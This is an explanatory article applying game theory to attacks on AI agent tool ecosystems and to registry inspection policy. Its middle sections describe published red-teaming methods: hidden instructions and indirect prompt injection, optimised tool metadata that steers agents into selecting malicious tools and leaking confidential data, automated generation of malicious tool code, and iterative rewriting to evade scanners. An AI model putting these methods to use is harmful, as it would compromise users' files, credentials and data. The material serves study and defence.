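# Game-theoretic models of attack and defence in AI agent tool ecosystems

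## What is a tool ecosystem, and how does an attack on it become a game?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. Besides writing text, the model can take actions such as searching a mailbox, running a script or booking a meeting. It takes these actions by calling tools, which are functions outside the model. The model receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and an input format. Many tools come from developers the user doesn't know, who publish them in public catalogues. Developers, catalogues, users and their agents together form a tool ecosystem.

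Such an ecosystem is open to attack because anyone can publish a tool and agents tend to act on text they read. Attackers and defenders also watch each other and adjust, so some researchers model the contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In physical security, analysts have used game theory to schedule airport patrols and catch poachers. Its application to AI agents is new. Most agent-specific models appear in preprints from 2025 and 2026, and many of their numbers are illustrative.

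### The path of a tool, and where an attacker gets in

Tools commonly come in one of two formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that servers use to offer tools to AI agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A skill, in the Agent Skills format, is a folder with a name, a description and written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts to run. Anthropic also developed this format and made it an open standard in December 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*). *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tool code, counts both as tools.

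Suppose a developer writes a tool that turns PDF invoices into spreadsheet rows and uploads it to a registry, a public catalogue or marketplace from which users install tools, MCP servers or skills. Hu and colleagues report that mcp.so had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and that skillsmp had more than 934,000 after several months. The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025. According to its launch announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), it holds information that developers report about their own servers, and its maintainers remove malicious entries after somebody flags them. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but this check doesn't show what the code does. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the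 code and to downstream marketplaces. In their moderation policy, the maintainers advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

A user then finds the invoice tool and installs it. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that most clients (the programs that run the agent and connect it to servers) treat installation itself as the trust signal and draw no further distinctions (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

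The model then decides when to call the tool. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a model discover and call tools on its own, but recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. With a skill, the agent reads only the name and description at startup, loads the full instructions once a task matches, and may then run the bundled code. A tool that runs on the user's device has the agent's privileges there. Hu and colleagues point out that these include access to the file system, and therefore to the agent's stored memory and the user's passwords and keys. The tool's output then goes back into the model's context, the running text the model uses to work out its next step.

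A malicious tool appears useful, but its description or code serves an attacker. According to Hu and colleagues, it succeeds only if users install it, the model selects it for some task, and its code does the harm. An attacker can enter the path at four points, the last of which doesn't require the attacker to supply a tool.

- The description. An attacker can word it so that users install the tool and the model prefers it to honest rivals, and can also hide instructions to the model in the text.
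- The code. The invoice tool may convert invoices perfectly well and copy the user's credentials to a remote machine at the same time.
- A later update. Security people call it a rug pull when an update turns a previously harmless, approved tool malicious. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so the user's approval may rest on a version that no longer exists.
- The data a tool returns. In an indirect prompt injection the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, to redirect what it does.

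Indirect injection works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single text and often has no reliable way to tell them apart, as Xu and Chen (2026) explain in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a code-execution tool. The attacker supplied only the event. Neither tool needed to be malicious, and scanning either one alone would have found little wrong. The maintainers conclude that risk depends on the whole session and is a particular concern when the session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out.

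### Players, moves and payoffs

A modeller who treats an attack as a game has to specify who the players are, what each can choose (its strategies), what each gains or loses in every outcome (its payoffs), who moves first, and what each player observes before choosing. The smallest useful version has two players with two choices each. A developer submits a tool and either attacks or stays honest, and a registry either inspects the tool or lets it through.

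| | Developer stays honest | Developer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registry inspects | Registry: −k; developer: 0 | Registry: −k; developer: −c − F |
| Registry does not inspect | Registry: 0; developer: 0 | Registry: −L; developer: V − c |

V is the attacker's gain from an undetected tool, c the cost of building it, F the penalty if the registry catches it, k the cost of one inspection, and L the defender's loss from an undetected attack. The honest developer's ordinary income is the baseline, so it appears as zero. The table assumes that the detection rate d, the probability that an inspection flags a malicious tool, equals 1. It is also reasonable to assume that V exceeds c, since otherwise nobody would attack, and that L exceeds k, since otherwise nobody would inspect.

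No cell of this table is stable. If the registry never inspects, the developer does better by attacking. The registry then does better by inspecting, and once it inspects, the developer does better by staying honest. But inspecting an honest developer wastes k, so the registry stops, and the developer does better by attacking again.

The registry and the developer can instead use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The registry inspects a share q of submissions, and the developer attacks with probability a (with many developers, a is the share who attack). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, mixed or not, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one. The equilibrium values of q and a are derived later, in the solution to the inspection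 game.

A cautious registry might instead choose the minimax strategy, which makes its worst-case loss as small as possible. In the table, this means inspecting every tool. The registry then loses k whatever the developer does, whereas any chance of skipping an inspection exposes it to the larger loss L. But a developer who cares about money would never attack if inspection were certain, so the registry spends k on every submission to stop attacks that such a developer would not make.

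The strangeness comes from the payoffs, because the table describes a general-sum game, in which the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant. When the registry catches a malicious tool, the registry loses k and the developer loses c + F. V also need not equal L, since a stolen password may sell for a few dollars while its theft ruins the owner's business. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, and minimax play by both sides is also a Nash equilibrium, a result John von Neumann proved in 1928. The defender in such a game can plan for the worst case without considering motives, because the attacker always wants to cause it.

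The choice of game also depends on timing. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after observing the commitment. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to antivirus scanning and specify that the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Similarly, a developer may know that the registry inspects 30% of submissions without knowing whether it will inspect a particular upload. Although the developer uploads before the registry inspects anything, the registry is still the leader if its inspection policy was in place before the upload and the developer could learn it, for instance by submitting throwaway tools and watching which ones disappear. If the developer cannot learn the policy, the two sides in effect choose simultaneously, and Nash equilibrium is the more natural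 solution.

Ecosystems differ in what else the players can observe. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the protocols but has no access to the user's particular agent or tasks. The registry can read a tool's description, but it can read the code only if the developer shares it. Many tools run on the developer's own server, which makes source code analysis impossible. MCP lets a developer attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. A malicious server can attach that hint and delete files anyway, so the maintainers require clients to distrust annotations from servers they do not already trust. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest developer can.

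Treating L as the registry's loss is a questionable simplification in the table, because users are the ones who lose their files and passwords. A registry that disclaims moderation may bear very little of L, and may therefore inspect less than its users would want. Models with more than two players, which are needed to describe real supply-chain incidents, separate the registry's loss from the users' loss.

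### Why a measured success rate is not enough

Tests of agent security usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through a given defence. The rate is measured on a fixed set of attacks, but attackers change their method once they know the defence.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools whose descriptions reveal the harm and 20% of those that hide it in code. If nine in ten past attacks were of the first kind, the scanner catches 83% of them. If attackers then learn how the scanner works and all switch to hiding the harm in code, its catch rate falls to 20%, even though the scanner itself hasn't changed.

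MacQueen and colleagues build their model around this problem. Their data covered 86 antivirus products, none of which detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that the malware samples targeted, and a company can run only a few products at once. Any fixed set, even the one with the best historical coverage, leaves gaps that attackers can target. MacQueen and colleagues therefore compute the best way to choose the set at random, assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities and responds optimally. In their evaluation, this method beat both the fixed sets with the best historical coverage and uniform randomisation. They estimated the payoffs themselves from public vulnerability data, and they recommend that users of the method replace these estimates.

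There is already evidence of the same adaptation in attacks on AI agents. Hu and colleagues write that detectors that read tool descriptions are often vulnerable to attackers who word the descriptions to evade them. Xu and Chen review a system that uses reinforcement learning to search automatically for stronger injections.

A success rate also doesn't measure how often attackers try. Total harm depends on this attack rate, a, too, which changes with the defence. A scanner that halves the success rate might deter most attackers if each attempt is expensive, but hardly any if a new malicious tool costs almost nothing to make.

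### Two meanings of "security game"

"Security game" has two meanings in this literature. In the strategic sense, which MacQueen and colleagues use, it is a contest between a defender and an attacker who both have something to gain or lose. In cryptography, it is a test in which a challenger sets up a system, secretly picks one of two versions of an experiment at random, and runs it with an adversary. The system counts as secure if no efficient adversary can make the two versions come out noticeably different.

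Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, bring the cryptographer's version to AI agents. They define three such games, on injected instructions, leaked secrets and misuse of tools. In the tool game the challenger fixes one permitted action and one forbidden action. In one version of the experiment the model reads a routine status message from a tool, and in the other it reads the attacker's text, which requests the forbidden action. The attacker wins if the model proposes it. The score, called the advantage, is a difference of two rates:

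advantage = (violations per attacked run) − (violations per harmless run)

Alpay and Alpay ran 576 tests on two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. No violation occurred in any harmless run. With no defence, the average advantage was 0.375, and in the tool game alone it was 0.938. Wrapping untrusted text in markers that label it as data gave 0.438, slightly worse than no defence, but with 48 attacked runs per defence the difference is only three runs, which is weak evidence of a real difference. A combined defence that strips the forbidden strings out before the model reads them reduced the advantage to zero. The design nearly guarantees this result, as the paper's proof shows, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a random string it has never seen.

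Attackers in these games do not pay for attacks, face penalties or choose whether to attack. The formal definition covers every efficient adversary, which is a stronger requirement than any strategic model imposes. However, the experiments use one prepared attack per task, and Alpay and Alpay exclude adaptive attackers who work over several turns. Their measured advantage is therefore a fixed success rate of the kind just described. A strategic model can use it as an estimate of how likely one attack is to get past one defence, but must still determine which attack an adversary who pays for attacks would choose.

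## What does an attacker choose when building a malicious tool?

In the inspection game, the developer decides only whether to attack. A real attacker also decides what to claim in the tool's description, what harm its code will do and how carefully to design both to avoid detection. These decisions determine how likely the attacker is to gain from the attack.

### The payoff as a product of probabilities

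A malicious tool has to meet the three conditions that Hu and colleagues set out (installation, selection and harmful code) and also get past any scanner in its way. If all of this happens the attacker gains V, and the tool costs c to build either way. So:

expected payoff = V × P(escape) × P(install) × P(select) × P(execute) − c

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. P(select), for example, is the chance that the agent chooses the tool once a user has installed it. If a scanner checks every tool, P(escape) is 1 − d. In the inspection game, the other three probabilities were in effect 1, because every undetected tool earned V. The formula leaves out the penalty F, which would subtract a further F × (1 − P(escape)).

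Suppose 1,000 people see the listing for a malicious invoice tool, and the attacker would earn $20 from each of them if every step worked, so V is $20,000. The tool costs $10 to build, and P(escape) is 0.8, P(install) is 0.01, P(select) is 0.5 and P(execute) is 0.95. The four probabilities multiply to 0.0038, so the attacker expects to gain $76, or $66 after the cost of building the tool.

| Change to the tool | Expected payoff |
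|---|---|
| None | $66 |
| The code always works | $70 |
| No scanner ever catches it | $85 |
| The agent always selects it | $142 |
| 2% of viewers install it instead of 1% | $142 |
| Everything is perfect except installation, still at 1% | $190 |

Raising the installation rate by one percentage point is worth as much to the attacker as making selection certain. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so at a 1% installation rate the attacker cannot gain more than $200, however good the code is. The smallest factor also has the most room to grow, so an attacker will usually work on it first unless raising it is very expensive.

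The factors also affect one another. Wording that makes the model more likely to select the tool may also make a scanner more likely to flag it, so the attacker has to choose the description and the code together.

### Writing a description that the agent prefers

When several installed tools could do a task, the model chooses between them by their metadata (names, descriptions and input formats). The attacker writes this metadata for the malicious tool. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study, BiasBusters, which found that a close match in meaning between the request and the metadata can strongly affect the model's choice.

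Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, treat the writing of metadata as an optimisation problem. They assume that the agent behaves as if it scored every tool for the request at hand and called the one with the highest score. An attacker can't see these scores, but can collect a fixed set of requests and a set of ordinary tools, add the malicious tool, and count how often an agent picks it:

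P(select) ≈ requests for which the agent picks the malicious tool ÷ all requests in the set

The attacker then searches for metadata that makes this share as large as possible. A language model writes a batch of candidate tools, the attacker measures the selection share of each, and the model writes new candidates from the existing ones. The method ranks the new candidates by

p + λ(p − p₀)

where p is the candidate's selection share, p₀ is the share of the version it came from, and λ sets how much weight improvement gets. The best candidates go into the next round. The search ends when a tool reaches a target share or the rounds run out. The finished metadata needs no injected instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for such instructions has little to find.

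Mo and colleagues tested the method on four models in ten simulated work settings, such as IT operations and portfolio management. The attacker knew the agent's field and tools in the targeted tests, and neither in the untargeted tests. For comparison, they asked a language model to write attractive metadata without any search. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent called the malicious tool.

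| Model | Targeted, no search | Targeted, with search | Untargeted, no search | Untargeted, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only the targeted tests. For three of the four models, knowing the agent's field and tools raised the rate much more than the search did. With GPT-4o-mini, the search added 9 percentage points in the targeted tests, while the targeted rate was 58 points above the untargeted one. An attacker who publishes in a registry probably falls between these two cases, since they know what the tool is for but not which competing tools a given user has installed. When the agents called tools through MCP, the rates were 81% to 88% for targeted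 attacks and 20% to 75% for untargeted ones.

In these experiments, an attacker needed to do little more than get the malicious tool selected. Each agent held an invented user's personal details, with instructions to keep them confidential, and the malicious tool listed such details among its inputs. The leakage score stayed within two points of the selection rate for every model, so an agent that called the tool nearly always handed over the data. In the targeted tests, the agents still completed between 86% and nearly 100% of their tasks, so a user would often have noticed nothing. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions to reject suspicious tools lowered targeted selection by at most 7 points and untargeted selection by 6 to 22 points.

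These rates would probably be lower in a real marketplace. The rival tools in the experiments did not change, whereas honest developers also improve their descriptions, and two attackers competing for the same task can't both win 90% of the calls. An attacker without access to the target must also develop the attack on a substitute agent, which is the setting *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) assumes. *ToolFlood* (2026) cites earlier results in which attacks on tool selection succeeded less often when the substitute model differed from the target.

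### Choosing the harm and writing the code

The code determines what the attacker gets out of a call. In their MalTool study, Hu and colleagues sort 13 harms by the security property that each one breaks:

- Confidentiality: sending the user's prompts to a remote machine, saving them locally for later collection, sending out stored files, searching for credentials, and misusing those credentials.
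- Integrity: adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base, deleting files, deleting database records, and downloading a program of the attacker's.
- Availability: taking over the processor, taking over the graphics processor (GPU), stalling the agent, and encrypting its files.

Some of these harms give the attacker something to sell or use, while others, such as a stalled agent, benefit only an attacker who profits from the disruption itself. Hu and colleagues don't assign a value to any of them.

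Their system, also called MalTool, prompts a coding model to write a tool that causes one chosen harm. It then runs the tool in a controlled environment and checks for the effect, for example whether a test file has disappeared. It also compares the code's structure with that of earlier tools for the same harm and rejects close copies. If a tool fails, the system prompts the model again. Hu and colleagues made 100 tools for each harm, 1,300 in all.

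The success rate was 100% for every harm because the system checks each tool and discards failures until one works. Without the checks, a single request produced working code between 2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the harm. With them, an accepted tool took an average of about 2.5 attempts from models with weakened or removed safety training and about 2.9 from models with it intact, so safety training added only about 0.4 attempts per tool. With commercial models, each tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents.

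Hu and colleagues also hid the harmful code inside 5,727 real tools, at points where it runs on every call. They ran 130 of these Trojan tools by hand, and all of them did their advertised job and also carried out the harmful action. P(execute) was close to 1 in this test, but the test environment kept its files where the code expected them. It could be lower on a user's own machine, where the credentials may be somewhere else or a sandbox may block access to them.

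The study then tested six detectors. VirusTotal combines many antivirus scanners, Bandit and Semgrep search source code for suspicious patterns, and the other three use language models to examine agent tools. The figures below are the published miss rates, averaged over the 13 harms. The last column covers 1,147 benign code repositories.

| Detector | Standalone malicious tools missed | Trojan tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
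|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Together the detectors flag 92% of Trojan tools (bottom row), but they also flag 66% of honest repositories (last column), so a flag is only about 1.4 times as likely for a Trojan as for an honest repository. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the flagged honest tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour, which suggests that most of these alarms are false. Deciding how a registry should act on such weak evidence requires an equilibrium analysis.

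Miss rates also vary around these averages by type of harm, and an attacker can exploit the differences. Among standalone tools, the six detectors together missed 8% of those that search for credentials and 85% of those that take over the GPU. If stolen credentials were worth $100 and stolen GPU time $15, then, all else being equal, the attacker would expect $8 from a credential tool and about $13 from a GPU tool. The attacker would choose the GPU tool, even though GPU time is worth less, because the tool is harder to detect.

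MalTool did not use detectors while generating code, so the miss rates it reports are for an attacker who ignores detectors. An attacker who tests a tool against detectors before publishing it should evade them more often.

### Searching for a tool that works and escapes

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools*, built a search that includes this testing. Their system, AutoMalTool, is for red teaming, which means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. It starts from an honest MCP server and rewrites a tool's description while leaving the code's function alone. The new description tries to make the agent call the tool with wrong inputs, such as a wrong price on a stock order, or misread what the tool returns. The search has four steps:

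1. A language model invents a realistic task for the tool and drafts a malicious description.
2. A model that stands in for a scanner judges whether the draft looks malicious.
3. If the draft passes, a simulated agent does the task once with the original description and once with the new one, and another model checks whether the intended harm occurred.
4. If the draft fails either test, a model rewrites it in light of the reasons for the failure and the search returns to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

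A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against what the other player is doing. AutoMalTool only approximates a best response to a fixed defence, because it stops at the first description that passes both tests, which may not be the most profitable, and because it tests against a stand-in scanner and a simulated agent instead of real ones. In checks for the journal version, accepted in May 2026, He and colleagues found that the stand-in scanner classified 55 of 60 tools correctly and that the simulated agent's result matched that of the real agents in 53 of 60 cases.

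One example shows that evading detection can conflict with controlling the agent. The stand-in scanner flagged the first draft of a malicious description for a stock-order tool. A rewrite got past the scanner, but the agent no longer reliably did what the attacker wanted. A second rewrite succeeded at both. An attacker who optimised only for evading the scanner would have published the first rewrite and gained little from it.

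He and colleagues ran the search on 494 combinations of tool, task and harm, using 53 tools for trading, messaging and file handling. On average, it produced a description that passed both tests in about 85% of cases, and each case took about 200 seconds and cost about 3 cents. They then tried a sample of these tools on four real agents, and 34.2% caused the intended harm. The 2025 preprint, which used two agents, reported 35.3%. The rate ranged from below 7% to 83% depending on the agent, the model and the task. In a smaller repeat with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, it was 27% to 57%, so newer models are vulnerable too.

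*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 66% across five models for handmade attacks that did not have to pass a scanner. Part of the gap may therefore arise because evading a scanner makes attacks less effective, though the models and tasks also differed.

The real scanners caught few of the malicious tools that AutoMalTool generated. MCP-Scan, which reads the tool's metadata, flagged 2.5% to 13.3% of them, depending on the server and the kind of harm. He et al.'s own version of Tencent A.I.G, which reads the whole package, flagged 7.5% to 23.4%. In their introduction, He et al. give overall detection rates of 11.1% and 23.4%. These match the results for wrong inputs on the trading server, and both scanners did worse in most other cases.

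P(escape) was therefore high in these tests, and 34.2% is an estimate of how often a poisoned description works once the tool is in use. Multiplying the two rates is unsafe because the descriptions that steer an agent most strongly may also be the easiest to flag. The study also gives no estimate of P(select), because each agent was connected to one server at a time and the poisoned tool did not compete with tools from other servers.

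### What cheap, varied tools do to the game

Automation lowers c. In the invoice example, a tool that costs $10 is profitable only if the product of the four probabilities exceeds 1 in 2,000. If the tool costs 3 cents, that threshold falls to about 1 in 670,000. Even if only a third of generated tools work on a real agent, a working one costs about 9 cents. These prices cover only model fees, but an attacker also needs accounts, somewhere to receive stolen data and a way to turn it into money. These other costs may now make up most of c.

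Automation also makes it easy to produce many different malicious tools. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools and an attacker publishes 20. If the 20 are copies, the scanner catches all or none of them, so the attacker has a 10% chance of keeping all 20. If they differ enough for the scanner to catch or miss each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The expected number of survivors is two in both cases, so variety doesn't raise the average gain at first, but it makes some gain much more likely and prevents the registry from using one caught tool to find the rest.

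MalTool's tools for the same harm varied in code structure, with an average similarity of about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical. But differently written programs can behave the same way when run, such as by reading the same credentials file, so a monitor that watches behaviour could catch them all. Detector results also differ sharply between harms, so tools that do the same harm probably don't escape detection independently of one another.

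Real attackers have so far shown little of this variety. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from the public ClawHub repositories and found that 86.3% used the same trick, in which a harmless-looking task first requires the user or agent to install a fake dependency. It attributes the pattern to a few large campaigns. The payoff formula predicts this pattern while a simple trick still works, since an attacker has no reason to put effort into variety until scanners start catching the trick. The sample may also understate variety, because people who find one copy of an attack can easily find the others.

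### Installation, value and penalties

There are at least laboratory estimates for selection, execution, escape and the cost of generation, but there is no good estimate for installation, which limited the whole attack in the worked example.

Song and colleagues built a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers each, and a random pick of three would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so their judgement gave them essentially no protection. When the researchers told participants that four servers were malicious, only one identified all four and eight identified none.

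That result shows that people can't tell good tools from bad ones, but it doesn't measure how often they install bad ones. Nearly a third of the tools in the mock marketplace were malicious, whereas *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%, although its methods may have missed others. An attacker therefore has to get users to notice the tool. A familiar name can help, because, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out, the command that installs an unofficial package can look just like the command for an official one.

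Download counts are not enough to estimate P(install), because they don't show how many people saw a listing and decided against it. They are also missing for most servers: Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data. The counts record installations, including repeated ones on new virtual machines, and may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

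Getting a server listed on a marketplace seems to be easy. Song and colleagues submitted one to three marketplaces with documentation that described it as a simulation of malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it safe to use. The code did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had little to find, but the marketplaces evidently didn't act on the documentation.

None of these studies measured V either, but there is some evidence that it is rising. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's finding that tools which act on the outside world grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. An attacker who controls a tool that can send payments or change files has more to gain than one who controls a search tool. But we can still only guess how much an attacker earns, after costs, from a stolen credential or a redirected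 payment, and the threshold for a profitable attack is proportional to that amount.

The penalty F is equally uncertain. He et al. inspected MCP marketplaces by hand and concluded that they don't appear to uniformly enforce strong publisher authentication or code signing. Where an attacker can return under a new name, F may be little more than having to open another account and losing the old one's reputation.

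## How often should a registry inspect tools, and how often will attackers try?

No cell in the inspection game's table is stable, so the equilibrium is mixed. Simple algebra then gives the inspection rate and the attack rate.

Inspection games date from the 1960s, when analysts used them to study arms control and disarmament. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as reliably and as early as possible. The example below applies the standard model to a tool registry, using illustrative dollar amounts.

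### Solving for the two rates

Suppose a malicious tool costs its developer c = $10 to build and earns V = $100 if it goes undetected. If the registry catches it, the developer pays a penalty of F = $50. An inspection costs the registry k = $5, and an undetected attack costs it L = $200. V is now an average that includes cases where nobody installs the tool or no agent selects it. For the invoice tool in the previous section, that average was $95.

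The detection rate d is 0.9, so one inspected attack in ten still gets through. The average payoffs are:

| | Developer stays honest | Developer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registry inspects | Registry: −$5; developer: $0 | Registry: −$25; developer: −$45 |
| Registry does not inspect | Registry: $0; developer: $0 | Registry: −$200; developer: $90 |

In a mixed equilibrium each player must be indifferent between its two choices, because a player who preferred one of them would choose it every time. If the registry inspects a share q of submissions, it catches an attack with probability qd. The developer then loses both the gain V and the penalty F, so:

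expected payoff from attacking = V − c − qd(V + F)

Staying honest pays zero. The developer is therefore indifferent when

q = (V − c) / (d(V + F)) = 90 / 135 ≈ 0.67

For the registry, skipping an inspection costs aL on average, where a is the attack rate. Carrying it out costs k + a(1 − d)L, the price of the inspection plus the attacks it misses. These are equal when

a = k / (dL) = 5 / 180 ≈ 0.028

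So the registry inspects two-thirds of submissions, and 2.8% of submissions are malicious. The registry's expected cost is aL, or about $5.56 per submission, of which $3.33 comes from inspections and the rest from successful attacks. The formula for q works only if it gives a value of at most 1, which here requires d to be at least 0.6. A later section covers weaker detectors.

If either player's rate moves away from these values, the other has a reason to change theirs. For example, if 5% of submissions were malicious, each inspection would prevent an average of $9 in losses and cost $5. The registry would then inspect everything, and attackers would lose $45 per attempt.

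### Why each rate depends on the other side's payoffs

Each player's rate has to make the *other* player indifferent, so the formula for q contains the developer's gain, cost and penalty, while the formula for a contains the registry's inspection cost k and loss L. Only d appears in both. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Submissions inspected | Submissions malicious | Registry's cost per submission |
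|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2.8% | $5.56 |
| L rises from $200 to $400 | 67% | 1.4% | $5.56 |
| k rises from $5 to $10 | 67% | 5.6% | $11.11 |
| V rises from $100 to $200 | 84% | 2.8% | $5.56 |
| F rises from $50 to $100 | 50% | 2.8% | $5.56 |
| c falls from $10 to 3 cents | 74% | 2.8% | $5.56 |

If the registry's loss from an attack, L, doubles, the registry ends up inspecting as often as before, with half as many attacks. It would inspect more at first, which would make attacks unprofitable. Some attackers would then drop out, until the extra inspections were no longer worth their cost. The registry's total cost doesn't change either, because the attack rate times the loss, aL, equals k / d, which doesn't depend on L.

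Raising the penalty also leaves the registry no better off. The registry inspects less, but the same share of submissions is malicious and more of the malicious ones get through. The added losses exactly offset the savings on inspections.

By the same algebra, the attack rate depends on how much of the loss the registry bears. Suppose users lose $200 from each undetected attack but the registry bears only $20 of it. The attack rate rises tenfold, to 28%, while the inspection rate stays the same. Users' average loss rises from about $2.20 to $22 per submission, but the registry's accounts would not show this because its own cost is unchanged.

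### When few developers would ever attack

The calculation assumes that enough developers are willing to attack, but most developers probably aren't, whatever the payoff. Let m be the share who would attack if they expected to gain from it. Even if all of them attack, an inspection prevents an average loss of only mdL. If m is below k / (dL), this loss is less than k, and the registry does best to inspect nothing and accept the attacks.

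In the example, the threshold is 2.8%. If 1% of developers would attack, a $5 inspection prevents only $1.80 of losses on average, so the registry does better not to inspect and loses $2 per submission. If 10% would attack, the earlier equilibrium returns, and slightly more than a quarter of those developers attack at any time.

The survey of 98,380 skills described in the previous section confirmed 0.16% as malicious. At that rate, with d = 0.9, an inspection pays only if a missed attack costs the registry more than about 700 times as much as the inspection. A 3-cent automated scan would pay if a missed attack cost more than about $21, and a $20 human review would pay if it cost more than about $14,000. These figures are rough, and more developers might attack if registries stopped inspecting.

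### What a public commitment is worth

So far, neither side has been able to observe the other's policy. Suppose instead that the registry announces its inspection rate and keeps to it, without revealing which uploads it will inspect. At exactly two-thirds, the developer is still indifferent between attacking and staying honest. At 67%, an attack loses the developer 45 cents on average, so a developer who cares only about money stays honest. The registry then pays only for inspections, and its cost per submission falls from $5.56 to about $3.35.

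The developer's expected payoff is zero in both cases, so the registry saves money without making the developer worse off, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. Even inspecting everything, at $5 per submission, costs the registry less than the equilibrium without commitment, provided that developers believe it will do so. Commitment also makes penalties useful to the registry. If F doubles to $100, a committed registry needs to inspect only half of submissions, and its cost falls to $2.50 per submission.

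Avenhaus and colleagues call this inspector leadership in their survey. Von Stengel (2016) found the same pattern in *Recursive inspection games* when the number of inspections is limited. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without committing to it, but commitment leads the other party to act legally for as long as inspections remain.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a game about placing sensors. A defender that can commit to a random policy does at least as well as it would in a Nash equilibrium, if an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. This is because the defender can always commit to its Nash strategy, and may find a better one. The paper also shows that commitment gains nothing when the defender's payoff is always a fixed negative multiple of the attacker's,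 which is not the case in the inspection game.

The result applies only if the draw stays hidden. Lin and colleagues give an example with two routes and one perfect sensor, where an attacker who sees the sensor's location takes the other route. Similarly, a malicious developer who knew which uploads the registry would skip could hide an attack in one of them.

Commitment can also make inspection worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose 2% of developers would attack if it were profitable. Without commitment, the registry inspects nothing because 2% is below the 2.8% threshold, and it loses $4 per submission on average. If it commits to inspecting 67% of submissions, it deters all of these attackers at a cost of $3.35 per submission. With these numbers, deterrence saves money once the share of willing attackers exceeds about 1.7%.

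The registry's promise is hard to keep because, once developers believe the announcement and stop attacking, the registry could save the whole $3.35 by quietly stopping inspections. Developers who suspect this will start attacking again, so the registry needs some way to commit itself to inspecting, such as an outside auditor who checks that the inspections took place.

The registry also shouldn't set the inspection rate just above two-thirds, because it has to guess V, the amount an attacker earns from an undetected tool. If V were actually $120, attacking would be profitable at a 67% inspection rate, and every willing attacker would submit a malicious tool. Inspecting 75% of tools costs only 40 cents more per submission and deters attackers who expect to earn up to about $135.

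### When the registry doesn't know whether attackers are watching

A registry may not know whether attackers have worked out its policy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked when this uncertainty matters. In their games, a defender divides a fixed number of resources, such as police patrols, among several targets, and the attacker chooses one target. A registry faces this problem if it can inspect, for example, 100 tools a day and must divide those inspections between payment tools, file tools and search tools. Inspections within the budget cost nothing extra, so their theorems don't cover the game in which the registry pays for each inspection.

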